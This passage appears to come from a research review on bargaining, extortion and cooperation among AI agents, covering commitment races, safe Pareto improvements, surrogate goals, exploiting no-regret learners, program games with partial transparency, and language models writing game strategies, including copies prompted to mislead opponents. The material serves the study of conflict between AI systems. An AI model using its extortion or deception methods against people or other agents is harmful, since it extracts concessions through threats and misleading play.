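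Defenders of the rule can argue that small disagreements do little harm and that neither side gains by exaggerating. In the $10 example, a difference of one dollar leads to a refusal about one time in six. Both players would do better if they agreed, so both have a reason to look for a shared standard.

DiGiovanni doubts that this is enough. He argues that a policy of making fair demands and punishing unfair ones solves the problem only in two situations. In the first, practically all the agents who matter settle on the same policy. Even agents who accept the same decision theory might not do so, because they could model the problem differently, have different evidence about other agents, or approximate the ideal calculation in different ways. In the second, X takes Y's policy as given and chooses the best reply to it. But Y has deliberately avoided adapting to X's policy, because adapting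 would let X exploit him. X may avoid adapting to Y's policy for the same reason, and demand more because she expects most agents to comply.

### Threats and hard bargains

One way to reduce the reliance on fairness would be to bargain flexibly over trades but never give in to threats. Yudkowsky's definition contains a version of this. If bargaining fails, an agent should get less than the Nash equilibrium payoff only if its opponent does too, which rules out paying a blackmailer.

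This test does not detect Press and Dyson's extortioner, X, because she cannot hold Y below his equilibrium payoff of 1. Every split she offers with a finite χ leaves him with more than 1, as an ordinary trade would. Compared with mutual cooperation, however, she is threatening to destroy 2 of his points each round unless he hands over more than half of them. Whether her demand is a threat or a hard bargain depends on whether we treat the equilibrium or mutual cooperation as normal. *Factors of extortion scenarios* likewise notes that extortion has the same payoff structure as bargaining over gains from trade, where the gain is that nobody carries out the threat.

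People often distinguish extortion from trade by asking how someone ought to behave. In the discussion of *Unpacking the Concept of "Blackmail"*, a LessWrong post, one participant said that selling food to a starving family becomes extortion when the family is so poor that the seller ought to give the food away. The money and the food might be the same whether the sale is trade or extortion, so an agent that looked only at payoffs could not tell the two apart.

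The probabilistic rule doesn't require this classification, because Y applies it to any demand for more than a fair share. But Y then has to know what the fair share is, so the disagreement about threats becomes a disagreement about fairness.

### Two agents who both refuse to adapt

Updateless agents can act on the commitment they would have wanted to make, without having rushed to make it. DiGiovanni accepts that this could prevent some careless mistakes in commitment races. For example, an agent that committed to one standard of fairness because it had never heard of another could revise its policy as a wiser version of itself would have wished.

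The conflict remains even when both agents reason carefully. Each does better if it ignores the other's demand when choosing its own, so both do, and they end up like two drivers in Chicken who choose at the same moment. Each will make a large demand if, before observing anything, it believes the other is likely enough to yield. If each puts the chance of a rival χ = 3 demand at 30%, below the previous section's threshold of 4/9, both make that demand, though each thought the other probably wouldn't, and both get 1. Each chose well given its beliefs, but nothing guarantees that the two agents' beliefs are compatible.

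Defenders object that this misdescribes updatelessness. An updateless agent has no reason to avoid information, because it has decided beforehand how it will react to whatever it learns. It can look at X's demand and accept it 73% of the time, as its policy prescribes. Such an agent therefore doesn't have to choose blindly, but it must still decide, from its prior, which facts its policy should respond to and how. A policy that responds to more facts can adapt to an opponent who will not back down, but it also gives opponents more to exploit. Agents who start with different beliefs about whom they will meet can reasonably make this tradeoff differently.

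### Making the clash less costly

Agents that fail to agree on what is fair could still agree to fight less destructively. Yudkowsky's post already suggests a way to do this. An agent whose fair outcome is 100 each could also list 98 for itself and 99 for the other side, then 96 and 98, and so on. If the other agent prepares a similar list from its own idea of fairness, they may settle on an outcome much better for both than open conflict.

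DiGiovanni explains why an agent might decline to take part. He imagines two AI systems, Friendly and Clippy, with opposed goals. Clippy is confident that Friendly will back down to avoid a costly fight. If both adopt the descending lists, Friendly will know that the costly fight isn't coming and may demand more, so Clippy opts out. To get Clippy to take part, Friendly would have to show convincingly that it will demand the same either way.

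Safe Pareto improvements build in that requirement. A Pareto improvement is a change that leaves nobody worse off and somebody better off. It is "safe" if this holds whatever strategies the agents were going to use, so they can adopt it without agreeing on what is fair. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies how to prevent conflict between powerful AI systems, published a research agenda on the idea in April 2026, crediting a 2022 paper by Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer with the first formal model. In 2024 DiGiovanni, Jesse Clifton and Nicolas Macé extended the idea to program games, using what they call renegotiation.

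A renegotiation program first bargains as it would have anyway. If this leads to conflict with another program of the same type, it proposes a milder outcome, which takes effect if both programs propose the same one. In the Center's example, two agents negotiate over a successor system. One demands a 50% share of the successor's values. The other demands 80% and would set off a doomsday device if refused. With renegotiation, they still make these incompatible demands, but each then tries to take control without using a doomsday device.

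Suppose, with the payoffs used so far, that X and Y each submit a program that demands χ = 3 in its own favour. Without renegotiation, both programs defect and both players get 1. Now suppose each program has a clause for this case that makes it cooperate with a probability of about 34% if the other program has the same clause. Both players then average 1.91, the same as either would have got by conceding. So neither does better by holding out against a known demand than by giving in to it.

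The clause helps only if it does not change what the players demand. In the commitment race with χ = 3, each player commits early with probability 4/9 and averages about 2.52. If the players keep to that probability and add the clause, the average rises to 2.69. But the clause also makes a collision no worse than conceding, so a player who can count on the clause loses nothing by committing early. If both therefore always commit early, they collide every time and average 1.91, less than they did without the clause.

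DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé therefore attach conditions. According to the Center, each side prefers to take part if the following hold:

- The other side's demand is the same as it would have been if this side had stayed out.
- Both can verify this, which means knowing how a program would have behaved against an opponent that it never met.
- Neither expects an opponent who stays out to bargain harder against those who take part.
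- Both settle on the same milder outcome, or on sets of acceptable outcomes that overlap in the right way.

The last condition could bring back the original bargaining problem, since each side may prefer a different improvement. The 2024 result avoids this by guaranteeing each agent at least what it would get by fully conceding. The proof also assumes that the agents commit independently of each other. The Center reports unpublished work suggesting that this assumption isn't essential, but the Center has not yet checked the case where one agent commits first and tries to influence the other.

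Researchers also disagree about how strict the first condition should be. An agent might demand 60% whether or not its opponent takes part, and so satisfy the condition as stated. But it might have demanded only 50% if it had known from the start that the opponent would stay out. Some researchers think this should disqualify the agent, because the prospect of a milder conflict has already raised its demand.

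A surrogate goal is another kind of safe Pareto improvement, meant for threats. Before any bargaining begins, Y gives the agent that will act for him a new goal that he doesn't otherwise care about. X can then threaten that goal instead of something he values. Y's agent has to give in to such threats as often as it would have given in to the real ones, so that X loses no bargaining power. X prefers the new target if carrying out the threat would hurt her slightly less. When the agent refuses and X follows through, nothing that Y originally cared about is damaged.

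The order of events may matter here too. An agent that already has the surrogate goal will suffer if X attacks it, so it has a reason to keep its demands moderate. If Y sets the demands first, knowing that the surrogate will absorb the damage, he has no such reason. The Center worries that early decisions could rule out the method. Its example is a developer who forbids an AI system to change its values without human approval. If nobody was left to approve the change, the system could not adopt a surrogate goal.

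## Whether prediction or commitment extracts the concession

Press and Dyson's extortioner fixes her strategy and doesn't need to predict how her opponent Y learns, whereas a shaper does predict this and can change her strategy as he learns. Both get more than an even split from an adaptive player, so we can't tell from the result alone whether commitment or prediction is responsible.

To separate prediction from commitment, suppose X can have either one without the other. She commits if nothing Y does during the match can change her strategy. She predicts if she knows how Y revises his strategy and chooses her own accordingly. The table compares an adaptive Y with a Y who has a theory of mind in Press and Dyson's sense, meaning he expects X to respond to what he does.

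| | Against an adaptive Y | Against a Y who expects X to respond |
|---|---|---|
| **X commits but doesn't predict** | X extorts, for example 3.73 to 1.91 | 1 each while Y holds out; X extorts only if he decides she won't relent |
| **X commits and predicts** | X extorts with the most profitable demand | X makes the largest demand she expects him to accept |
| **X predicts but doesn't commit** | X leads Y to cooperate and changes her strategy as he learns | X foresees his refusal and settles, for example at 3 each |
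| **X does neither** | Usually 1 each | Y can extort X, for example 3.73 to 1.91 |

Either prediction or commitment is enough for X to extract the concession from an adaptive Y. If X commits to an extortionate strategy, Y can raise his own score only by raising hers. If she can predict Y, she knows where his adjustments will take him. Having both also lets her choose a better extortion factor. A very high factor leaves Y so little reward for cooperating that he may not notice it, so if X knows the smallest gain he notices, she can keep the factor just low enough for him to see the reward.

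If X can predict Y but cannot commit to a strategy, her foresight hurts her against a Y who expects her to respond, because she sees that he will refuse and lowers her demand. If she can commit but cannot predict him, she takes a risk, because Y may hold out for a long time in the mistaken hope that she will relent. If she can do neither, she is the adaptive player, and Y can fix an extortionate strategy of his own.

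### What commitment alone can earn

The leader's payoff, or Stackelberg value, is the most a player can get by committing to a strategy first when the other player then plays his best reply. The leader may commit to a randomized strategy, and if several replies are equally good for the other player, the definition assumes he picks the one that is best for her.

The leader's payoff depends on what she can commit to. In a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, the leader, X, can commit only to a probability of cooperating. Y defects whatever that probability is, so X does best by defecting too and gets 1. In a single round of Chicken, X gets 5 by committing to go straight, because Y then swerves. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, X can commit to a rule that responds to Y's moves, and her payoff approaches 4.33 as she raises χ.

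This gives us a way to measure prediction. Commitment can explain any score up to the leader's payoff. If X scores more than that, Y must not be playing his best reply, and X must be profiting from the way Y deviates from it.

### Learners that give up more than a leader could take

Much of the research on this concerns no-regret learners, whose average regret per round shrinks towards zero however the opponent plays. A learner's regret is the score it would have got by playing its best single move in every round against the same opponent moves, minus the score it actually got.

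Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, proved that X can average almost the leader's payoff against any such learner if none of the learner's moves is dominated. She plays a strategy very close to the leader's in every round. Because her strategy never changes, the learner learns the best reply to it. X doesn't need to know which algorithm the learner uses.

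Deng and colleagues also identified three cases in which X can't do better than the leader's payoff in the long run, even if she knows the algorithm exactly:

- the two players' payoffs add up to the same total in every round
- the learner has only two moves
- the learner has no swap regret, which is a stricter standard than having no regret.

For each of the learner's moves, swap regret compares what the learner scored in the rounds where it played that move with what another move would have scored in those rounds.

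Outside these cases, X can sometimes get more. Many standard algorithms are mean-based, which means that they almost always play a move whose total score so far would have been at or near the top. Deng and colleagues constructed a game that takes advantage of this. Here it is with 0.01 as the small positive payoff (X's payoff first):

| | Learner plays Left | Learner plays Middle | Learner plays Right |
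|---|---|---|---|
| **X plays Top** | 0, 0.01 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| **X plays Bottom** | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The leader's payoff is 0. X would like to play Bottom against Right, but if she plays Bottom more than half the time, the learner's best reply is Middle, and she loses 2. If she plays it half the time or less, no reply gives her more than 0 on average.

Now suppose X plays Top for 500 rounds and then Bottom for 500. After the first half, Left would have earned the learner 5 points, Right 0 and Middle −500, so the learner is playing Left. Once X switches, Left loses a point per round and falls behind Right after about five rounds. Middle is now the best reply, but its total is still about −495 and doesn't catch up until the match ends. The learner therefore plays Right for about 495 rounds, giving X 2 points in each, or an average of about 0.99 per round over the whole match.

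Commitment cannot explain this score. If the learner had known X's schedule, it would have played Left and then Middle, and X would have averaged −1. She profits because the learner gives old rounds as much weight as new ones. She needs to know little else, because the same plan works against every mean-based learner.

The learner ends with about 0 points, which is no worse than it does against the leader's best commitment in this game. It also has almost no regret, because no single move would have earned more than 0 over the whole match. *Mean-based algorithms* (2026) therefore argues that such learners are "predictable" but not necessarily "exploitable". Still, the learner could have earned almost 500 points by playing Middle in the second half.

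*The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (2026) cites a result that a seller in an auction can extract almost the entire value of the trade from a buyer who uses a mean-based learning algorithm. Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, notes that this is more than the seller could earn by committing to a price.

### Learners that stay at the leader's payoff

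Hartline explains why X's plan fails against a learner with no swap regret. When the learner switches to Right, it starts a new account for the rounds in which it plays Right, and the 500 earlier rounds count only towards the account for Left. X is now always playing Bottom, so Middle immediately looks better than Right in the new account.

According to *Learning vs. Optimizing Players in Budgeted Games* (2026), low swap regret is also necessary, in a precise sense, for this protection. But when players have budgets, as in advertising auctions, a learner cannot guarantee low regret. Hartline adds that protection requires stronger conditions in games with private information or several stages.

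The protection can also take a long time to work. In one of Hartline's examples, the leader's payoff is 0, but X gets 1 if she plays Up and the learner plays Left. Against Up, the learner gets only slightly less from Left than from Right. If the difference is 0.01 and the learner's average regret is still 0.005, X can average 0.5.

X may also struggle to find the right strategy. *Learning Local Stackelberg Equilibria from Repeated Interactions with a Learning Agent* (2025) studies an X who doesn't know the learner's payoffs, and notes that computing the best long-term plan against a mean-based learner is NP-hard in general, meaning that no known method is fast in every case. *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (2023) gives a game in which the number of rounds X needs to find even the leader's strategy grows exponentially with the number of moves if the learner is mean-based, but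 only polynomially if the learner has no swap regret. A long memory therefore makes a learner harder to probe, though easier to exploit once X knows how it works.

With more than one learner, X may not even get the usual leader's payoff. *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) gives an example with two learners. Their moves can become correlated, so she can't count on them to reach the Nash equilibrium that the usual definition of the leader's payoff assumes.

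### Why these learners defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma

Deng and colleagues' assumption about dominated moves excludes the Prisoner's Dilemma, but that game is simple to analyze. With X's moves held fixed, Y scores 2 points less by cooperating than by defecting when X cooperates, and 1 point less when she defects. Each round in which he cooperates therefore adds to his regret compared with always defecting. If his average regret shrinks to zero, the fraction of rounds in which he cooperates must also shrink to zero.

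Such a learner can't be extorted. Against the χ = 3 strategy, he and X each end up with a payoff of 1 a round. Like a tit-for-tat player, he passes up the extra 0.91 a round he would gain by giving in.

The regret calculation goes wrong because X's moves depend on Y's. If Y always cooperates with X, a χ = 3 extortioner, she cooperates in 7/11 of rounds. Defecting against those same moves would have earned him 39/11, or 3.55, a round instead of 1.91, so his regret is 1.64 a round. But if he defected, she would soon stop cooperating and he would get 1 a round.

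An alternative is to compare Y's score with what he would have got if X had responded to his different moves. Arora, Dinitz and Marinov (2018), in *Policy Regret in Repeated Games*, call the shortfall policy regret and prove that in some settings a learner cannot keep both it and ordinary regret low. Against the extortioner, for example, Y's ordinary regret is 1.64 a round and his policy regret is zero if he cooperates. If he defects, his ordinary regret is zero and his policy regret is 0.91 a round. They also show that the two standards don't conflict when the opponent uses the same kind of learning algorithm.

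*Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues, 2026) proposes a version of regret for players whose strategies depend on the history of play. By this measure, two tit-for-tat players have almost no regret. By the ordinary measure, each has a regret of 2 per round with the payoffs used here, because defecting against a player who always cooperates would earn 5 instead of 3.

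Counting X's responses lets Y learn to cooperate, but it also makes extortion possible. To have no regret of this kind against a fixed χ = 3 strategy, Y must average 1.91 per round, which gives X 3.73. Extortion therefore works only on a player who compares ways of playing the whole repeated game, including how X responds to each. Press and Dyson's adaptive player does this by adjusting his four probabilities according to his long-run score.

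Liu and colleagues show that no learner can keep this regret low without restrictions on how much the players remember and how they vary their strategies. One of their algorithms works when opponents change their strategies slowly. An X who commits doesn't change hers, so she gives Y the best conditions for learning to accept her demand.

*On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies* (2022) illustrates the general difficulty with a partner who might be either of two types. Whatever the learner does, it risks scoring less than the best strategy for the partner it has. The same can happen in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose X either always cooperates or cooperates only until Y's first defection. If Y never defects, he gets 3 a round from the first type when he could have had 5. If he defects once to find out which type X is, he can get no more than 1 a round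 from the second type after that. Y can't learn from experience whether to run this test, so he needs some prior belief about X.

### Does it pay to think more steps ahead?

Another way to isolate prediction is to give simulated players different depths of theory of mind. *How much does it help to know what she knows you know?* (de Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij, 2013) does this in rock–paper–scissors, two five-move versions of it, and a bidding game. An order-zero player expects the opponent to repeat her past moves. An order-one player works out what an order-zero opponent would do, an order-two player works out what an order-one opponent would do, and so on. Players above order zero can also fall back on a lower order if it predicts better.

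These are zero-sum games in which the leader's payoff is 0, so commitment gains nothing and any advantage must come from prediction. In the rock–paper–scissors games, each pair played 20 games in a row, and de Weerd and colleagues averaged the scores over 500 trials for each combination of learning speeds. Players with first- and second-order theory of mind clearly beat opponents one order below them. Third-order players had only a small advantage over second-order players, and fourth-order players had almost none over third-order players. In the rock–paper–scissors games, the result between fourth- and third-order players depended mainly on who learned faster.

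An order-three player gains little because his opponent becomes unpredictable. An order-two player can't model an opponent of order two or higher, so she loses confidence in her predictions and goes back to simpler play. When the order-three player exploits this, she recognises what he is doing and switches again. De Weerd and colleagues also found that in rock–paper–scissors, a better memory for the opponent's past moves seemed to help more than a model of the opponent's mind.

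Even these gains depend on how the losing player chooses its moves. A no-regret learner would not keep losing to a deeper thinker in a zero-sum game, because the first of Deng and colleagues' three cases applies. The simulated players are easier to predict because they usually pick the move that looks best, without deliberately randomizing.

Devaine, Hollard and Daunizeau (2014), in *Theory of Mind*, compared competition with coordination by simulating players with five depths of theory of mind, from zero to four. They ran all 25 pairings 500 times in each of two games. In hide-and-seek, where one player wins what the other loses, the deeper player always scored more, though by a smaller margin when the gap in depth was larger. In battle of the sexes, where the players want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes, depth beyond two brought no advantage, and the highest scores went to players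 of depth one with deeper partners.

Devaine and colleagues then let the more successful depths of theory of mind spread through a population. The deepest players took over when every game was hide-and-seek, but a mixture of depths one and two survived when every game was battle of the sexes. *Agent-based models for higher-order theory of mind* (De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij, 2014) likewise found that orders one and two helped in trading, which can benefit both sides, and that higher orders brought diminishing returns.

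Devaine and colleagues report that their players defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma at every depth. Each player predicts the opponent's next move and gives the best reply to it, and defecting is the best reply to either move, however deeply the player reasons about what the opponent thinks. To accept extortion, or to refuse it for a strategic reason, a player has to consider how today's move will affect the opponent's later ones. A player of depth one who does this has more of a theory of mind, in Press and Dyson's sense, than a player of depth four who doesn't.

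### Best replies to a known strategy

In *Using a theory of mind to find best responses to memory-one strategies*, Glynatsi and Knight (2019) use the term differently again, for a player who knows her opponents' probabilities of cooperating and optimises against them. In each of 1,000 trials, they drew two random memory-one opponents and searched for the single memory-one strategy that scored best against the pair, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. They then measured its distance from the nearest zero-determinant strategy with the extortionate baseline by summing the squared differences between the probabilities.

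The average distance was 0.34 and the median 0.17. On this scale, tit for tat is at 0 and always cooperating at about 1.24. Always defecting is at only 0.06, so a strategy can have a short distance without extorting anyone. Glynatsi and Knight conclude that the best reply is often not extortionate. We should expect this, because extortion works by giving an adaptive opponent a reason to cooperate, and their opponents never change strategy. The experiment measures the value of knowing how an opponent plays, but not of knowing how he learns.

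More elaborate modelling did help when there was more to learn. In 152 further trials, Glynatsi and Knight gave the player a longer memory that included the opponent's first two moves. She never did worse than the best memory-one player and often did better. This doesn't contradict Press and Dyson's theorem about memory, because the theorem concerns a single opponent. In evolving populations, a player who recalculated her strategy as the mix of players changed was on average 4.4% more likely to take over than one who didn't.

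The same knowledge can also lead to different actions. The probing player that Lee and colleagues designed uses its estimates to try to outscore its opponents. It usually cooperates with players of the other type while its own type is rare, and defects against them once its own type is common.

### An experiment that would separate the two

The closest existing test is Lu and colleagues' work on the shaper M-FOS. Against an opponent that gave the best reply to each new strategy, M-FOS gained about 87% as much over mutual defection as it did against a naive learner. Committing to one strategy per match was enough to produce that gain. Prediction probably explains why the naive learner scored less than it could have by always defecting. But M-FOS learned a different strategy for each opponent, so the comparison changes both the opponent and the strategy.

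A cleaner experiment would vary the two factors in the table independently. All the Xs would train against the same kinds of learner and have the same computing power. Half would choose one strategy before the match and keep it, while the other half could revise theirs as often as Y revises his. Within each half, some would receive a true description of Y's learning rule and others a false one. Each X would then play a new adaptive Y in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0.

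If commitment extracts the concession, the Xs who can't revise should average well over 3 even with the false description, and the true description should add little. Under the same hypothesis, the Xs who revise as often as Y should gain little from knowing his rule. If prediction extracts it, Xs should score substantially higher with the true description than with the false one, whether or not they can revise. The clearest evidence of prediction would be a Y who averages less than 1.

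The experimenters would then repeat all four conditions with a Y who expects X to respond, and tell him in half the matches whether she can revise her strategy. If he gives in only when he knows she can't, he is giving in because of her commitment. If he gives in just as often when he isn't told, she may have predicted how long he would hold out.

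## How much agents must see of each other, and what experiments show

The results about program games assume that each program receives the other's complete source code. Real agents usually have less information. They may be able to test another agent without seeing its code, or may know only that the same company built them both. In these cases, whether cooperation and extortion are still possible depends on how much a player can change his program without the other player's program reacting.

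### Programs that receive a belief

Duclaux and colleagues give each program a belief about its opponent instead of the opponent's code. The belief lists the programs the opponent might have submitted, with a probability for each. A fixed rule determines which belief each program produces in the other. If all programs produce the same belief, neither side gets any information about the other, and choosing a program amounts to choosing a move in the ordinary game. If each program makes the other certain which program it faces, the game is equivalent to the program game with readable code.

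FairBot, which cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will, can be adapted to this setting. The adapted version adds up the probabilities of the programs on the list that it can prove would cooperate, and it cooperates if the total reaches a threshold called its caution. If it assigns a 60% chance to the opponent being another FairBot and a 40% chance to the opponent always defecting, it cooperates with a caution of 0.5 and defects with a caution of 0.7. Unlike the original, the adapted version can be exploited, since the opponent may turn out to be the defector.

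### Changes that the other side cannot see

In this model, a player has undetectable deviations if he can always switch to a program that makes whatever move he wants but produces the same belief in the other player's program. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if both players have undetectable deviations, the only equilibrium outcomes are the Nash equilibria of the ordinary game, which in the Prisoner's Dilemma means mutual defection. The theorem covers equilibria in which neither player chooses randomly between programs.

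To see why, suppose that X's and Y's programs cooperate with each other. By assumption, there is another program Y could use that X's program cannot distinguish from his current one, but that defects on the belief it will receive. If Y switches to it, X's program gets the same input as before and still cooperates, so Y gets 5 instead of 3. The original pair was therefore not an equilibrium. The same argument works in any game, because a player who can change his move unseen will switch to a best reply unless he is already playing one. Conversely, every ordinary equilibrium remains an equilibrium, since two programs that ignore their inputs can play it.

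In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players defect in any equilibrium if even one of them can hide changes to his program. If Y can, his program must defect in equilibrium. X would then get 0 by cooperating, and she can guarantee herself at least 1 with a program that always defects, so she defects too.

A player can reveal a lot about his program and still be able to deviate undetected. X might know who wrote Y's program, how long it is and which language it uses, but this doesn't help her if a cooperator and a defector could both fit that description. Testing can also fail. If X tries Y's program on sample inputs, Y can submit one that cooperates on all of them and defects on the input it gets in the real game. Testing deters him only if his program can't distinguish the real input from the samples.

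### What an extortionate split requires

Duclaux and colleagues' programs never randomise, so their model leaves out the extortionate pair in which X's program cooperates with probability 7/11 and Y's always cooperates. But we can work out how reliably each program must detect a change in the other for that pair to be stable. Assume that if one player submits a different program, the other's program detects the change with some probability and defects. Otherwise it plays as agreed, and it never detects a change that hasn't happened.

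Y gets 21/11 if he keeps to the arrangement. If he defects, he gets 39/11 when X's program misses the change and 1 when it detects it. He has no reason to defect if the chance of detection is at least 9/14, or about 64%. X gets 41/11 by keeping to the arrangement, 5 by defecting undetected and 1 if Y's program detects her defection. A detection chance of 7/22, or about 32%, is enough to deter her.

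| χ | X's program must detect Y's change at least | Y's program must detect X's change at least |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% of the time | 50% of the time |
| 2 | 58% | 38% |
| 3 | 64% | 32% |
| 5 | 72% | 26% |
| 10 | 82% | 22% |

The more X demands, the less Y loses if she catches him deviating, so she has to watch him more closely. X also has more to lose as her share grows, so Y doesn't need to watch her as closely. As X gets worse at detecting what Y does, the most she can extort falls, until she can't extort him at all. For example, if X's program detects 60% of changes, she can't raise the extortion factor above 2.25 and still have Y always cooperate.

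### Cooperation at different levels of transparency

Duclaux and colleagues simulated partial transparency with the same eight programs they had used to study readable code. The payoffs were 3, 2, 0 and −1. Adding 1 to each gives 4, 3, 1 and 0, so the temptation to defect is weaker than in the examples here.

Duclaux and colleagues measured transparency as the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the belief removes, from 0 to 1. They also compared two kinds of signal. Programs look alike under behavioural signals if they make the same moves against most opponents, and under syntactic signals if their code has a similar structure. For each level of transparency and caution, they listed the equilibria and repeated their simulation of evolving populations.

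Cooperation appeared abruptly as transparency increased. With behavioural signals and a caution of 0.8, every equilibrium at a transparency of 0.47 was mutual defection. At 0.48 a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared, and every simulated population reached it. At a caution of 0.5, the threshold was only 0.14 with behavioural signals and 0.07 with syntactic ones. At a caution of 1, programs cooperated only if they were certain, so full cooperation required full transparency. Below the threshold, populations ended in mutual defection, except in three narrow ranges of low transparency where they cycled without settling.

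These thresholds apply to one small set of programs and depend on an assumption about how long consistency proofs have to be, which is an unsolved problem. Under the opposite assumption, high transparency still led to full cooperation, but there was no longer a single threshold. Duclaux and colleagues also have not shown that more transparency always helps. A more informative belief makes it easier to punish a defector, but it also changes the inputs of all the other programs, which may change their moves.

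### A single measure of similarity

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) reduce the information further in *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, where each program sees only one number, which measures how different the two programs are.

In their main example, each player chooses a threshold for his program. Each program receives a number equal to the gap between the two thresholds plus random noise between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each program, and cooperates if that number is no higher than its own threshold. If both players choose a threshold of 1, both programs always cooperate. If Y lowers his to 0.9, the gap is 0.1, and X's program cooperates 90% of the time. Y's program cooperates only 80% of the time, because its threshold is also lower. With payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, Y gains 0.2 from his own defections and loses 0.3 from X's, so he does better to leave his threshold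 at 1.

With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the same change would raise his average from 3 to 3.08, so full cooperation is no longer stable. The players can still settle on equal thresholds of up to 2/3. At 2/3, each cooperates two thirds of the time and averages 2.56. Reducing the noise wouldn't help, because the players could shrink their thresholds in proportion.

Extortion can also be an equilibrium when players see only a single number for how much their programs differ. Oesterheld and colleagues prove a folk theorem that any division giving both players more than their threat points is an equilibrium under some measure of difference. The measure in their proof outputs 0 if both players submit the prescribed programs and 1 if either submits anything else. The prescribed programs could be the extortionate pair, in which one always cooperates and the other often defects, so this measure has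 little to do with similarity in the ordinary sense.

They therefore ask what happens if the measure has to meet some natural requirements, for instance that no program looks more similar to a given program than its own copy does. In certain symmetric games, the best equilibrium is then unique and gives both players the same payoff. The proof requires that each move add a fixed amount to each player's payoff, whatever the other player does. This is true with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, where defecting always gains a player 1. With 5, 3, 1 and 0, defecting gains 2 against a cooperator and 1 against a defector, so the theorem doesn't apply.

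Learning programs did not find these equilibria easily. Neural networks that started from random settings and took turns adapting to each other generally ended up defecting. The networks cooperated part of the time if Oesterheld and colleagues first trained them to cooperate with copies of themselves and defect against random programs.

*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) uses similarity differently, as evidence of what the other player will do. A player considering a switch in strategy assumes that each other player will make the same switch with probability *b* and otherwise keep their current strategy. At *b* = 0, the stable outcomes in which everyone plays the same strategy are the ordinary symmetric Nash equilibria. At *b* = 1, which describes exact copies, everyone plays the strategy that gives the best result when all players use it. This is a graded version of Hofstadter's argument,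 and causal decision theorists raise the same objection to it.

With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a cooperator expects 5 − 4*b* from defecting outright, so he keeps cooperating if *b* is at least 1/2. But if *b* is 0.6 and he defects only 10% of the time, he expects about 3.01, slightly more than the 3 he gets from mutual cooperation. Ruling out small departures like this requires a *b* of at least 2/3.

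### Revealing secrets only to a matching program

Players who know each other's strategies can still end up in conflict if they have private information. In DiGiovanni and Clifton's territorial dispute, the first country has to make an offer without knowing its opponent's strength. Suppose the territory is worth 100, each side loses 10 by fighting, whoever wins, and the opponent would win with a probability of 70% if its army is strong and 30% if it is weak. A strong opponent then expects 60 from war, and a weak one 20. If the first country thinks there is a 20% chance that the army is strong, it does best to offer 20. That gives it 68 on average, whereas offering 60, which even a strong opponent would accept, would leave it with 40. But a strong opponent rejects an offer of 20, so there is a 20% chance of a war in which the two sides lose a total of 20.

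Programs that disclose their owners' private information only to each other can prevent this war. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that such programs can support any feasible division that gives every player at least what he could secure under punishment, given what he knows about himself. Earlier results on commitment without disclosure also required that no player gain by lying about his private information. That condition is unnecessary here because disclosure is verifiable, so nobody can lie.

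The proof uses programs that respond only to one exact set of partners. DiGiovanni and Clifton also build a more flexible version from Oesterheld's simulation program. It simulates the other programs to check whether they disclose and cooperate, but with a small probability ε it discloses or cooperates without completing these checks. An opponent can exploit this, but if the game's highest payoff is 1 and ε is 1%, the opponent gains at most about 0.02.

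Letting agents read each other's code can expose private data, because a program's text may contain it. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest keeping the strategy and the private data in separate modules. Alternatively, copies of the agents could inspect each other inside a sealed environment that releases only their decisions and erases itself if a copy tries to send out anything else.

Disclosure removes the reason for war, but the countries still have to agree on a split. In the example, any split that gives the strong country between 60 and 80 is better than war for both sides, but the strong country would like a split near 80 and the other would like one near 60.

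### Learning to cooperate with a transparent opponent

These results describe which programs would be stable, but agents still have to find them. In *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents*, Hutter (2020) trained pairs of simple agents to play a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma over and over. Each agent could predict the other's move and respond to it. To prevent an infinite regress, each had to act without a prediction at least 0.1% of the time. Training adjusted how often an agent made a prediction, what it did without one, and how it responded to each predicted move.

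Agents that treated their opponent as fixed always learned to defect. Agents that used LOLA, or the related method SOS, to take the opponent's learning into account reliably learned to cooperate, with policies much like Oesterheld's simulation program. Transparency made cooperation possible, but the agents also had to anticipate each other's learning to reach it. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) cites this work as showing that transparent learners don't reach cooperation, but that is true only of the agents that treated their opponent as fixed.

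### Language models that read and write strategies

Language models can read an opponent's program and write a reply without training on the game. To test how well models understand such programs, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner first gave 12 of them the code of 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds against an opponent who always cooperates.

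The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini from April 2025, was right 88% of the time when the researchers removed comments and replaced the names of the strategies. It was still right 84% of the time when they scrambled nearly all the names in the code, so it wasn't just recognising familiar labels. Models made more mistakes on strategies that randomise, partly because the correct answer depends on luck. For instance, a χ = 3 extortioner that opens by cooperating would never defect in the ten rounds about 22% of the time.

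The question is also much easier than the one a player faces in a program game. The answer is "yes" for both tit for tat and an unconditional cooperator, but a player who wants to defect would need to tell them apart. However, models released since 2025 are considerably better at programming, so these scores probably understate what current models can do.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had copies of Kimi K2, an open model from July 2025, write programs to play each other. Each match lasted ten rounds, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. After each match, each copy saw its opponent's last program and wrote a new one, for ten matches in all. The programs could read each other's current code during play. The researchers told some copies simply to maximise their score, others to do so cooperatively and without deception, and others to mislead the opponent when that would help them.

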